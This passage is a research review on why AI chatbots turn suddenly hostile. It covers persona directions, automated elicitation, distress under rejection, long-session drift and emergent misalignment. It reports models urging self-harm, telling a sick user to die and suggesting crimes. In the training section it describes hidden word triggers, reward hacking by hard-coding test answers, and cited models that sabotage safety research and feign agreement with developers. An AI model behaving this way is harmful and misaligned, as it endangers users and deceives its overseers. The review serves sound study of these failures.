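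Marks and colleagues point to features, which are patterns of activity inside models that respond to particular ideas. Many features stay much the same from pretraining to post-training. One study they describe found an internal direction for "evil" behaviour in chat models and broke it down into features for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories, which also responded to examples of those things in pretraining text. Another study found that features related to chatbots, including the old Alexa, are often active when a model talks to a user.

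*Story Imprinting* (2026) also supports the account. It reports that a model's Assistant can take on the traits of human characters after the model is trained on stories about them.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *The Assistant Axis*. They studied Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, whose internal workings are open to researchers. They wrote five different instructions for each of 275 roles, from consultant and tutor to ghost and demon, and had the models answer the same 240 questions under each instruction. A judge model checked whether each answer was in character.

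While a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which can be treated as positions in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers averaged the activations over the answers for each role, then looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, were at one end, and roles such as reviewer and consultant were at the other. The model's ordinary Assistant was very near the consultant end.

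The Assistant Axis is the average position of the ordinary Assistant minus the average position of the fully played roles. The base versions of the models contain much the same direction, which suggests that post-training built on a helpful kind of character that was already there.

Moving a model along the axis changed how it behaved. When the researchers told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally said Alibaba had developed it. When they pushed its activations away from the Assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo.

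### Which conversations move a model away from the Assistant

Lu and colleagues had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 exchanges per conversation. Coding and writing help kept all three models near the Assistant end. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about whether AI is conscious moved them well away from it. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation tended to bring them back.

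The latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, whatever the model's previous position. A model's state can therefore change substantially in one exchange, which fits the suddenness of some hostile replies. But a homework question closely resembles the requests that kept these models in place. If Gemini works the same way, slow drift is a poor explanation for its message to the student in Michigan, and something specific in that conversation is a more likely cause.

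To test whether distance from the Assistant persona leads to harm, the researchers started 2,750 conversations in which a model played a role, then followed each opening with 440 different harmful questions. Models further from the Assistant end answered harmfully more often, but the correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52. Models playing angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant end, but the demons gave more harmful answers. Leaving the Assistant persona makes bad behaviour possible, but how the model then behaves depends largely on the character that replaces it.

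In some of the long conversations, harm built up over many messages, although the models never became abusive. Llama gradually began to claim a special bond with a simulated user in distress, and when the user spoke of leaving the world behind, it encouraged the idea. Qwen promised another simulated user, who was withdrawing from everyone else, that it would be with them forever.

Models can drift in longer sessions, even on topics that looked safe. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models from 10 organisations in long coding sessions and found that some drifted substantially, while one hardly changed. The models changed mostly in tone and in how they described themselves. Neither a model's developer nor its use of written reasoning predicted how far it would drift.

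### Holding the model in place

Lu and colleagues then tried to prevent the drift with a method called activation capping. At several layers of the network, it applies this rule to the activations $h$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $v$ is the direction of the axis, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the model's position along it, and $\tau$ is the minimum allowed position. If the minimum is 10, the rule does nothing to a model at 12, but it moves a model at 7 up to 10 without changing anything else about the activations. The researchers set the minimum near the Assistant's usual position.

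In tests on Qwen and Llama with 1,100 prompts that told the model to adopt a harmful character, capping cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent. It caused no overall loss on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions and emotional intelligence. In a replay of the conversation with the user in distress, the capped Llama identified the danger and suggested contact with other people.

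Changing only the position on the axis changed the replies, which is good evidence that the axis has something to do with the harm. But around 40 per cent of the harmful replies remained, the users in the long conversations were simulated, and none of the models was among the most capable of its time. The experiments also didn't measure unprovoked insults.

The minimum also depends on the language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) located the axis separately for 31 languages in the same Qwen model. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the Spanish axis scored 0.911 against the English one, and the Swahili axis scored only 0.378. In all 30 other languages, the ordinary Assistant was below the minimum set for English. A cap designed in English would therefore interfere with normal replies in Swahili, and developers may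 have to calibrate it for each language.

### Doubts about the word "persona"

Researchers disagree about how literally to take the characters. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis but treats it only as a measuring scale, not as the one true direction of the Assistant. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reserves the word "persona" for a stable, recognisable set of beliefs, values and traits, and notes that many characters a model plays may not qualify. A single hostile message provides very little evidence for identifying a persona in this sense.

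The Assistant character may be poorly defined. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises an argument by the blogger nostalgebraist that post-training describes a fictional character without filling in the details, and that the model fills the gaps with patterns it has learned. If so, a strange reply may be what the model predicts the Assistant would say in a situation the description doesn't cover, rather than a sign that the model has dropped the character.

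Marks and colleagues are unsure how much their account covers. They discuss whether the model has goals of its own and only plays the part of the Assistant, or works more like an operating system, running the character without any goals of its own. They also warn that features carried over from pretraining may simply be the easiest to find, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

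On this account, some very unhuman mistakes are failures to play the Assistant well. For example, a model may say that 3 + 5 = 8 is incorrect and then that it is correct. This explanation may be right, but it makes the account harder to disprove because almost any reply will fit. A kind reply can be attributed to the Assistant, a cruel one to another character, and a nonsensical one to a bad performance.

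A simpler explanation doesn't involve characters. Hostile sentences follow hostile sentences in human writing, so a model that predicts text well will continue an attack once it has begun. This explains why an attack stays coherent. The persona account better explains why pushing a model along one direction gives an economist persona a birthplace in São Paulo, because it predicts that a model's name, history and values will tend to change together.

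To explain a sudden hostile reply, it would help to measure the model's position on the axis just before the first hostile token. If that position was already far from normal, the context had probably moved it. Otherwise, the cause could be an unlucky random choice of token or a change that the axis doesn't capture.

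## What in a conversation can set off a hostile reply?

If a hostile reply is long and coherent, something in the context probably made it likely before the first hostile word. That context may be a single question or a session lasting hours. Researchers have tested both, and several lengths in between.

### One ordinary question

*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogues more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour that a single message can bring out, with no earlier conversation. The research organisation Transluce published the catalogue in July, with over 175,000 transcripts. The transcripts come from six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra and two versions of Qwen3.6.

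Some of the patterns are harmless, such as when DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat, but others are not. Inkling answered a question about cleaning grout with a sexual proposition. When a user asked for a meaningful ritual to seal a promise with a friend, Nemotron 3 Ultra told the two of them to injure themselves. When a seriously ill user described the cost of their care and asked how to help their family, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B replied that the loving thing to do was to die.

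The same reply then included a crisis line number and a statement that the user's life had value. So a model can stop being hostile partway through a reply.

Behaviour like this is too rare to find easily by chance, so the researchers automated the search. One method, a white-box method that could use the model's internal workings, altered prompts step by step until they brought out a chosen behaviour. The other, a black-box method that could use only the replies, generated and tried a large number of prompts.

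A judge model then used a list of yes/no questions to decide whether each reply showed the behaviour. The wording of the questions mattered a great deal, because an automated search tends to find any loophole. With the first version of the self-harm questions, the judge flagged some replies that suggested nothing dangerous. A person reviewed samples and marked the judge's mistakes, and a language model rewrote the questions until the judge and the person agreed consistently. The judge was Gemma 4 31B, one of the six models in the study, so it also judged its own replies.

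The researchers grouped similar prompts and drew many new replies to estimate how often each behaviour occurred. Some behaviours appeared in 1 per cent of replies, while others appeared consistently. If a question produces a harmful reply 1 per cent of the time, a user who gets one and asks the same question 20 more times has an 82 per cent chance of never seeing another. Failing to reproduce a harmful reply is therefore weak evidence that the question did not set it off.

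These rates apply to prompts that a program selected because they worked. They don't measure how often the public receives such replies, which depends on how many people write similar messages.

Chowdhury and colleagues do not yet know why the prompts work, but the wording suggests some possible reasons. The user who wanted a ritual asked for something physical and visceral. The user who asked about grout dwelt on being exhausted and dirty, which a model might associate with a different kind of writing. The ill user listed the family's losses in money and years, almost like an arithmetic problem. If a model treats its context as evidence about which character is speaking, phrases like these could make the usual Assistant seem less likely. These are guesses until someone removes the phrases one by one and measures again how often the prompts work.

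The problem occurs in more than one generation of models. On *3b1b Talent*, 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, Transluce describes its earlier work on Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. It trained programs to write realistic prompts and rewarded them when a prompt brought out the target behaviour. Transluce also found ordinary-seeming messages that led models to encourage self-harm.

### Repeated rejection

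Some models behave normally at first and deteriorate when a user keeps telling them they are wrong. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) tested this on nine models from seven families, including Google's open-weight Gemma and its commercial Gemini. Many of the tasks were number puzzles with no solution. Others were questions of fact or opinion, or requests that real users had sent to chatbots. A simulated user rejected each answer, usually in neutral words such as "No, that's not right. Try again." In some conversations the rejections were sarcastic or insulting.

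The researchers collected 4,000 replies from each model at a temperature of 1. A judge model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10, where 5 or more meant strong negative emotion. A second judge model rated a sample of 260 replies, and 78 per cent of its scores were within one point of the first judge's.

In eight-turn puzzle conversations (a turn is one user message and its reply), more than 70 per cent of runs with Gemma 3 27B scored at least 5. The figure was below 1 per cent for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. At the top of the scale, its sentences broke down into capital letters and crying faces.

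Nearly all of this emotion concerned the model's own performance. Gemma wrote that it was "clearly failing spectacularly", and Gemini 2.5 Flash apologised for its "astounding inability" to solve a puzzle. Such text is disturbing, but it neither attacks the user nor encourages self-harm, so it isn't a sudden hostile reply. Another of the experiments, in which a model played a user who dismissed or threatened several open-weight models, supports this distinction. A judge scored the conversations for anger, fear, depression and frustration, and Gemma scored highest for everything except anger.

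Some replies are borderline hostile. Gemini Flash once wrote that it would not respond to any more messages saying "Wrong" or "Incorrect", which was defiant but not abusive.

Gemini's users had already seen this kind of despair. Soligo and colleagues cite press reports from August 2025 that Gemini was calling itself a failure and that Google was working on a fix. Sometimes it deleted an entire project after an apparent crisis of self-worth. Gemini's threat to the student in Michigan differed from these episodes because it attacked the user and followed ordinary homework questions rather than repeated rejections.

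The instability seems to come from post-training. The researchers took replies in which Gemma had expressed distress, cut them off after 20 tokens, before any emotion appeared, and had several models continue them. On the puzzles, post-trained Gemma expressed strong negative emotion in 6 per cent of its continuations, compared with 2 per cent for the base version. The post-trained versions of Qwen and OLMo expressed none. Post-training had made such emotion less common in those two families and more common in Gemma. The researchers could not tell which part of post-training was responsible because they had no access to Google's training records.

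Their proposed fix was further training by direct preference optimization on only 280 pairs, each with a calm and a frustrated reply to the same number puzzle. This cut the average share of replies scoring 5 or more from 35 to 0.3 per cent. The improvement carried over to factual questions and longer conversations, and Gemma did no worse on tests of mathematics, science and emotional understanding. Training on 650 calm replies without frustrated ones for contrast did not help.

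The fix is better at preventing a collapse than at stopping one already under way. When the researchers started the repaired model near the end of a very distressed reply, 38 per cent of its continuations still scored 5 or more. Polite models similarly continued a harmful answer once someone had supplied its opening. The fix could also teach a model to hide signs of distress while leaving their cause in place. In Gemma, the internal signs of negative emotion fell too, but Soligo and colleagues would still prefer developers to avoid the problem during the original post-training.

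### Repeating one letter

A request with almost no meaning may also make a model behave erratically. In a video shared on social media, a woman asks Emma, an audiovisual chatbot from the company Nuance Labs, to say the letter A 100 times without stopping. The Free Press Journal reports that Emma responded reluctantly at first, then complied, but soon began producing unintelligible words. Its voice grew stranger, and it ended with what sounded like a demonic laugh.

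This evidence is anecdotal. One video can't show how often this happens or what the user had said beforehand, and the newspaper gives no explanation from Nuance Labs.

Very little speech or writing consists of a single letter repeated 100 times, so the model's training may have given it little guidance about what comes next. Any error it made would then have become part of the context it continued from. If that is what happened, the laugh was closer to gibberish than to hostility. It may also have been a sound nobody planned, unlike Alexa's laugh in 2018.

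### Long sessions with Bing

In February 2023 Microsoft let early users try a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, discussed psychology with it and asked about its inner desires. The chatbot declared its love for him and, according to *Bing Unbound*, made remarks such as "You're married, but you love me". GeekWire reported that the conversation disturbed Roose so much that he couldn't sleep afterwards.

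That is intrusive rather than abusive, although the chatbot was rude to some other users. Roose had also invited the chatbot to talk about itself, and in the Assistant Axis experiments, conversations about an AI's inner life were among those that moved models away from their usual persona.

Microsoft thought long conversations were the problem. It wrote in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone Microsoft had not intended. According to My TechDecisions, one reason Microsoft gave was that a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering. This is plausible because the latest question becomes a smaller part of the context as the session grows, and any strange replies stay there as examples to continue from.

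Microsoft then limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic with a cleared context. The company said that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

Clearing the context removes everything that has built up, including odd replies, emotional subjects and the user's own tone. An improvement after the limit would therefore not show which of these had caused the hostile replies.

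Microsoft's later post, *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions*, attributed the problem to "a handful of cases" and said that internal testing would not typically find such long and intricate sessions. Many users wanted longer chats back. Microsoft soon allowed 6 turns, and Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* reports a later increase from 10 to 15. Microsoft had first reported trouble in chats of 15 questions, so by the time it raised the limit to 15 it must have been more confident in the chatbot or more tolerant of its lapses.

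Later systems also had trouble with long conversations. Morrin (2026) notes in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that OpenAI has acknowledged its safeguards are less reliable in them. Morrin also describes an OpenAI test of conversations about suicide and self-harm that ran to 40 turns. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation grew, but the October version remained more stable.

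### A formula for the tipping point

Two physicists at George Washington University have tried to calculate when a model will switch from good text to bad. They published a formula in April 2025 and developed it in two later papers, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) and *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026).

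The idea depends on attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each earlier piece of text influences the next. Pieces that resemble the current text have more influence. Johnson and Huo represent each piece as a vector, a list of numbers taken from inside the model. They average the vectors of six good phrases, such as "The Earth is round", to get $B$, and those of six bad phrases, such as "The Earth is flat", to get $D$. They then compare vectors using the dot product, which is larger when the vectors point in similar directions and are longer.

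For a conversation made up of pieces $P_i$, the formula is:

$$n^* = \frac{\sum_i \left(P_i\cdot B - P_i\cdot D\right)e^{P_i\cdot B/T_{\text{eff}}}}{\left(B\cdot D - B\cdot B\right)e^{B\cdot B/T_{\text{eff}}}}$$

The result $n^*$, rounded up, is the number of good pieces the model writes before the first bad one. $T_{\text{eff}}$ is a constant that depends on how the model scales its attention.

The numerator measures whether the conversation so far is more like $B$ or $D$. If it is negative, the conversation is more like $D$ and the model produces bad text immediately. If it is positive, the model starts with good text, and the denominator determines whether it later switches. When $B\cdot D$ is greater than $B\cdot B$, each good piece of text the model writes brings it closer to writing a bad one. This can happen if $D$ is a longer vector than $B$, even though nothing should resemble the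 good text more than the good text itself. When $B\cdot D$ is less than $B\cdot B$, good text reinforces itself and the model never switches to bad text.

Johnson and Huo illustrate this with two-number vectors. $B$ is (0.8, 0), $D$ is (0.9, 0.5) and the user's question is (0.4, −0.3). With $T_{\text{eff}}$ set to 1, $n^*$ is 2 for a conversation that contains the question twice. Adding two pieces of other content at (0.2, 0.2), which lean towards $D$, reduces $n^*$ to 0.14, so the model writes one good piece before the switch. If the added pieces are at (−0.2, −0.2) instead, $n^*$ rises to 3.3 and the model writes four good pieces first. According to the formula, a remark on another subject can hasten or delay a bad reply.

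The researchers tested the formula on six small models, with 124 million to 410 million weights, by asking whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. In 16 of 18 cases, the formula correctly predicted whether bad text would come immediately or later, but always guessing "immediately" would have been right in 13. A method that is right 72 per cent of the time, as that guess was, would score 16 or more out of 18 about 9 per cent of the time by luck.

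A test with a seventh model, Pythia-12B, which has 12 billion weights, brought the total to 19 of 21. Johnson and Huo compare this result with a coin toss, which is easier to beat than always guessing "immediately". In these tests the software always chose the most probable token, so the bad text did not depend on random sampling.

Negation caused errors. The vector for "The Earth is not flat" is close to the one for "The Earth is flat", so the formula can treat a correction as the falsehood it corrects. Scripted assistants that use word matching to find a passage to read out have a similar weakness.

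The evidence about commercial chatbots is less direct. Johnson and Huo point to research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found harmful content in 53 per cent of 1,200 ChatGPT-4o replies to high-risk prompts. They could not inspect ChatGPT-4o's vectors, so they argue that general features of the results, such as harm rates that differ between topics, fit the formula. Many other explanations would fit those features too. They also calculated vectors for eight of the prompts, but in a different model, Pythia-12B.

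The most interesting test uses 207,443 chatbot replies from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Its predictions were published 11 months before the logs became available. The share of earlier content that was undesirable was the strongest predictor of another undesirable reply, with an odds ratio of 4.7, where 1 means no effect. An undesirable user message immediately before the reply had a ratio of 2.7. Conversation length had a ratio of 1.04, which was not distinguishable from no effect. If the same is true elsewhere, Bing's long sessions went wrong because of the undesirable content that had built up in them rather than the number of turns.

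This test used labels for the messages rather than vectors from inside a model, so it does not show that the formula's mechanism was at work. Conversations that stay on one topic could produce the same order of effects, because many earlier messages reveal the topic more reliably than one does. Johnson and Huo reject this explanation, arguing that the two content measures would then have had similar ratios, and they argue that no other rival explanation predicts the same order.

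Claims about deployed products go well beyond the evidence, because none of the seven models had been post-trained as an assistant, and a commercial product adds a system prompt and often an output filter. Johnson and Huo accept that post-training can move $B$ and $D$ so far apart that the switch never happens, but they expect new subjects or hostile prompts to bring it back. That is possible, but testing it would require the internal vectors of a modern assistant. The formula also requires someone to choose the good and bad phrases in advance, which is easy for a question about the shape of the Earth but much harder for an unexpected insult in a conversation about homework.

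### Gradual risk and sudden replies

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) found little sign of a single tipping point in 810 mental-health conversations, which they simulated using a method called SIM-VAIL. They created 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as getting approval for a risky action or becoming emotionally close to the chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for up to 10 turns per conversation. The researchers told it not to ask directly for step-by-step self-harm instructions.

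A judge model scored each reply for concerning behaviour, from 1 for none to 10 for clearly harmful. The scores rose as the conversations went on, most steeply when the simulated user had mania or psychosis. An earlier version of the study, *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (2026), states that risk accumulated "rather than arising abruptly". Much of the harm came from behaviour that is often helpful, such as warmth and agreement. If a chatbot agrees with a user who believes the neighbours are watching them, it may encourage the user to share more elaborate suspicions, which the chatbot then also accepts.

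The judge's scores are reasonably credible. Twenty-seven clinicians rated 488 exchanges in total, and their scores correlated more closely with the judge's (0.49) than with one another's (0.41). They also found most of the simulated exchanges realistic. But the researchers accessed the models through programming interfaces, without the extra safeguards and memory that a consumer product might include.

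These results do not contradict *WeirdChat*, partly because the two studies looked for different things. Chowdhury and colleagues searched for and kept messages that made the chatbot fail immediately. Weilnhammer and colleagues started with types of people and examined harms that often need earlier conversation to develop, such as dependence on the chatbot. They also instructed their simulated users to steer the chatbot towards a safety failure, so some of the rise may reflect growing pressure from the user.

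An average can also rise smoothly when individual conversations do not. If the score in each of ten conversations jumps from 1 to 8, each on a different turn from the first to the tenth, the average climbs steadily from 1.7 to 8. Weilnhammer and colleagues also sorted their conversations into four groups. Risk stayed low in one group, built up gradually in another, and rose and then fell in a third. In the fourth, which they call "early escalation", concerning behaviour appeared after the first turn and stayed high.

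A gradual change within one conversation can lead to a sudden hostile reply. Suppose the model can open its reply with only two tokens, one polite and one hostile, at a temperature of 1. The hostile token's score is 9 below the polite one's on the first turn, and the gap narrows by 1 each turn after that. The chance of a hostile opening is about 0.01 per cent on the first turn, 2 per cent on the sixth, 12 per cent on the eighth and 50 per cent on the tenth. The chance that at least one reply opens with the hostile token is only 3 per cent over the first six turns, but 70 per cent over all ten. A user would probably see a run of polite replies and then an attack, although the context had been changing at a constant rate.

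Weilnhammer and colleagues' last experiments suggest that both the history and the latest message matter. They found the first reply in a conversation that scored 7 or more, then had the chatbot respond again to the user message just before it and to a calmer version of that message. The calmer version led to much less concerning replies. Because they generated new replies to both versions, the difference was not simply due to chance in the original reply.

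They then kept the user's message the same and replaced the chatbot's concerning reply with a safer one. The chatbot's next reply was also less concerning, and the difference was still detectable five turns later. So a concerning reply results from the earlier conversation and also becomes part of the context for later replies.

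## How can training make a model hostile without anyone intending it?

A model's weights are already fixed when a user writes to it, so training determines how easily a message can make it hostile. Training can make a model less polite even when the training examples contain no threats or insults.

### Insecure code and broadly harmful answers

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a model OpenAI used in ChatGPT, to write unsafe computer code. Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training on a small set of examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes this set as 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with an answer that had a security flaw. The users in the examples hadn't asked for flaws, and the assistant never mentioned them.

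The fine-tuned model also behaved differently in conversations unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recall in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published their study in 2026.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear in two control experiments, one using secure code and the other using insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Training on flawed code was therefore not enough by itself to cause the effect. The model apparently learned something from the difference between helpfully supplying a flaw on request and inserting one without telling the user.

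In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times each. A judge model rated 17 to 35 per cent of the answers as both coherent and misaligned. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on good advice from the same fields instead, no model gave more than one such answer in 240.

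Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user said they needed money quickly and asked for ten ideas, the model's list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. The original GPT-4o had suggested freelance work. In the same experiments, subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice, and a person checking the data is more likely to miss the subtle errors.

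The researchers chose questions that leave room for a harmful answer, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, so these percentages don't apply to everyday use. A request to convert miles to kilometres gives the model much less opportunity to answer harmfully.

### A harmful character made stronger

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona the model had already learned from its pretraining text. If the training examples show an assistant giving thousands of bad answers, the model could learn each mistake separately, or it could become more like a character who gives bad answers, which would make all of them more probable at once. That character also has opinions about money, power and other people, so the model's answers on those subjects change too.

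To look for such a character in GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into features. They compared about 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning and selected 1,000 whose activity had risen. They then changed the strength of each one while the model was writing:

$$h' = h + \alpha d_f$$

Here $h$ is the model's activations, $d_f$ is the direction of feature $f$, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the change. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it.

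Ten features affected misalignment most strongly. The most powerful, which the researchers called the toxic persona, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others were active on sarcasm or satire. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned versions behave better.

Experiments with reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's own attempts at a task, provided further support. When Wang and colleagues rewarded reasoning models for wrong answers, the models also became misaligned, even though a score contains far less information than a written example. The written reasoning of some models included mentions of a "bad boy persona".

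In work at Anthropic, Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by another method. They compared a model's activations under system prompts that told it to be evil with those under prompts that told it to be kind, and called the differences persona vectors. Narrow fine-tuning shifted models along such vectors.

Misalignment may also involve losing good traits. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features became less active after harmful fine-tuning, and that strengthening them again repaired the model. When the researchers weakened these features in a healthy model, many did little to make it misaligned, so their loss is probably only part of the cause.

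Vetter and colleagues found the same general pattern in their four models. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single feature that responded to attempts to create an "evil" chatbot made 62 per cent of the model's answers misaligned, while fine-tuning made at most 35 per cent misaligned. Strengthening randomly chosen features almost never made answers misaligned, so the effect was not just due to disturbing the model. But only a fifth of the features the researchers had picked as likely candidates did so, and how much a feature changed during fine-tuning did not predict how much influence it had.

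They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the influential features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Training on a villain's speech from a web page therefore seems less risky than training on examples of an assistant answering badly, although the phrasing of model-written text may also matter.

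### Does the effect depend on closeness to the training data?

Li, Dai and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, 2026) argue that a general evil persona is the wrong explanation. They used the distance between a prompt and the training data to predict how harmful a fine-tuned model's response to that prompt would be. To calculate the distance, they compared the original model's activations for the prompt with its average activations for the training prompts, using the same similarity score that Alexa Prize teams used to match text, and subtracted the result from 1.

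The researchers tested 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations on 12 combinations of model and dataset. Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful replies, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. In the original models, the correlation was only −0.07. The researchers averaged the harm scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the method is better at predicting trends than individual replies.

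When researchers rewrote datasets in a different format without changing the content, for example by turning medical advice into computer code, misaligned answers fell by 52.5 per cent on average. If training had simply given the model an evil persona, the format should not have mattered so much.

Another experiment suggests that a single repair is unlikely to work for every model. Removing a model's own misalignment direction from its activations reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, but removing a direction taken from a version trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3 per cent.

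The comparison with models told to be evil is less convincing. Across four such models, the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.08, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that fine-tuning does something different. But the individual correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, so the models differed widely despite the near-zero average.

Distance from the training data can predict which prompts will bring out harmful replies, but it doesn't explain why a model trained on bad car advice recommends crime instead of a bad mechanic. The evidence better fits a combination of the two accounts, in which the model adopts a harmful persona mainly in contexts that resemble its training. *Persona Corruption and Role Miscasting* distinguishes this possibility from one in which fine-tuning makes every role the model plays somewhat worse.

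### Ordinary words that act as triggers

Dubiński and colleagues show how a harmful persona can stay hidden. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, including one in which the user was bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

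Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations produced a larger effect. Even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to no more than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions. When a system prompt specified answers in the form of Python text, the figure was 25 per cent. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational control data also became misaligned when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts.

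A model like this could help a user politely for weeks and then turn hostile when the user mentions a boat. Neither the user nor a developer who tested only standard questions would have reason to suspect that word.

The same experiments suggest that further training may not fully repair a model. Wang and colleagues had almost eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code with only about 120 examples of secure code. But Dubiński and colleagues found that some misalignment remained even after training on 10,000 examples of good conversation, and that it reappeared when a prompt resembled the original coding data.

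*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason for caution about quick repairs. The models it studied also seemed to recover after a few good examples, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were equalised, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

Fine-tuning a model on wrong trivia answers can make it more harmful. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers and scored their harmfulness from 0 to 1. The average rose from 0.07 to 0.71, then fell only to 0.43 after training on the right answers. These scores are high partly because the questions were provocative and the researchers counted only the worst of ten replies. The misaligned models also rated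 themselves as more harmful, so asking a model about itself might be an easy way to detect the problem.

### Rewards that encourage the wrong behaviour

Reinforcement learning poses another risk besides bad examples. A model can exploit a flaw in the grader to earn a high score without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. For example, a programming model might work out which answers the tests expect and write them directly into its code.

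MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks became misaligned outside those tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) says that those models sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in training runs where it never learned to. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented the wider change, much as an educational reason had made training on insecure code less harmful. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such prompts in the models they tested.

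An attempt to build the same permission into the model beforehand backfired. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as useful for finding flaws. The model's answers then described reward hacking favorably, but after learning to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that weren't trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

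This evidence is more relevant to scheming than to sudden abuse. The tests included opportunities to blackmail someone or frame a colleague, but did not specifically measure unprovoked insults. In earlier experiments by Wang and colleagues, models that had learned to cheat showed more deception and sabotage but gave no misaligned answers on the main set of questions.

A much older accident shows how a reward can produce offensive text directly. In 2019 OpenAI was training GPT-2, a model with 774 million weights, to write text that people would rate highly. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) describes the project. The training reward had roughly this form:

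$$R = r - \beta D$$

Here $r$ is the predicted human rating, $D$ measures how far the text has moved from what the original model would write, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for that distance. Without the penalty, training can produce a model that writes gibberish with high predicted ratings.

While reorganising the code, someone introduced an error that reversed the sign of the rating, so text rated −3 earned 3 points. Reversing the whole formula would also have rewarded the model for drifting into nonsense, but the same error affected the sign of the penalty, so drift was still penalised and the text stayed fluent. In effect, the model was learning to maximise $-r - \beta D$, where $r$ is the rating and $\beta D$ is the penalty for drift.

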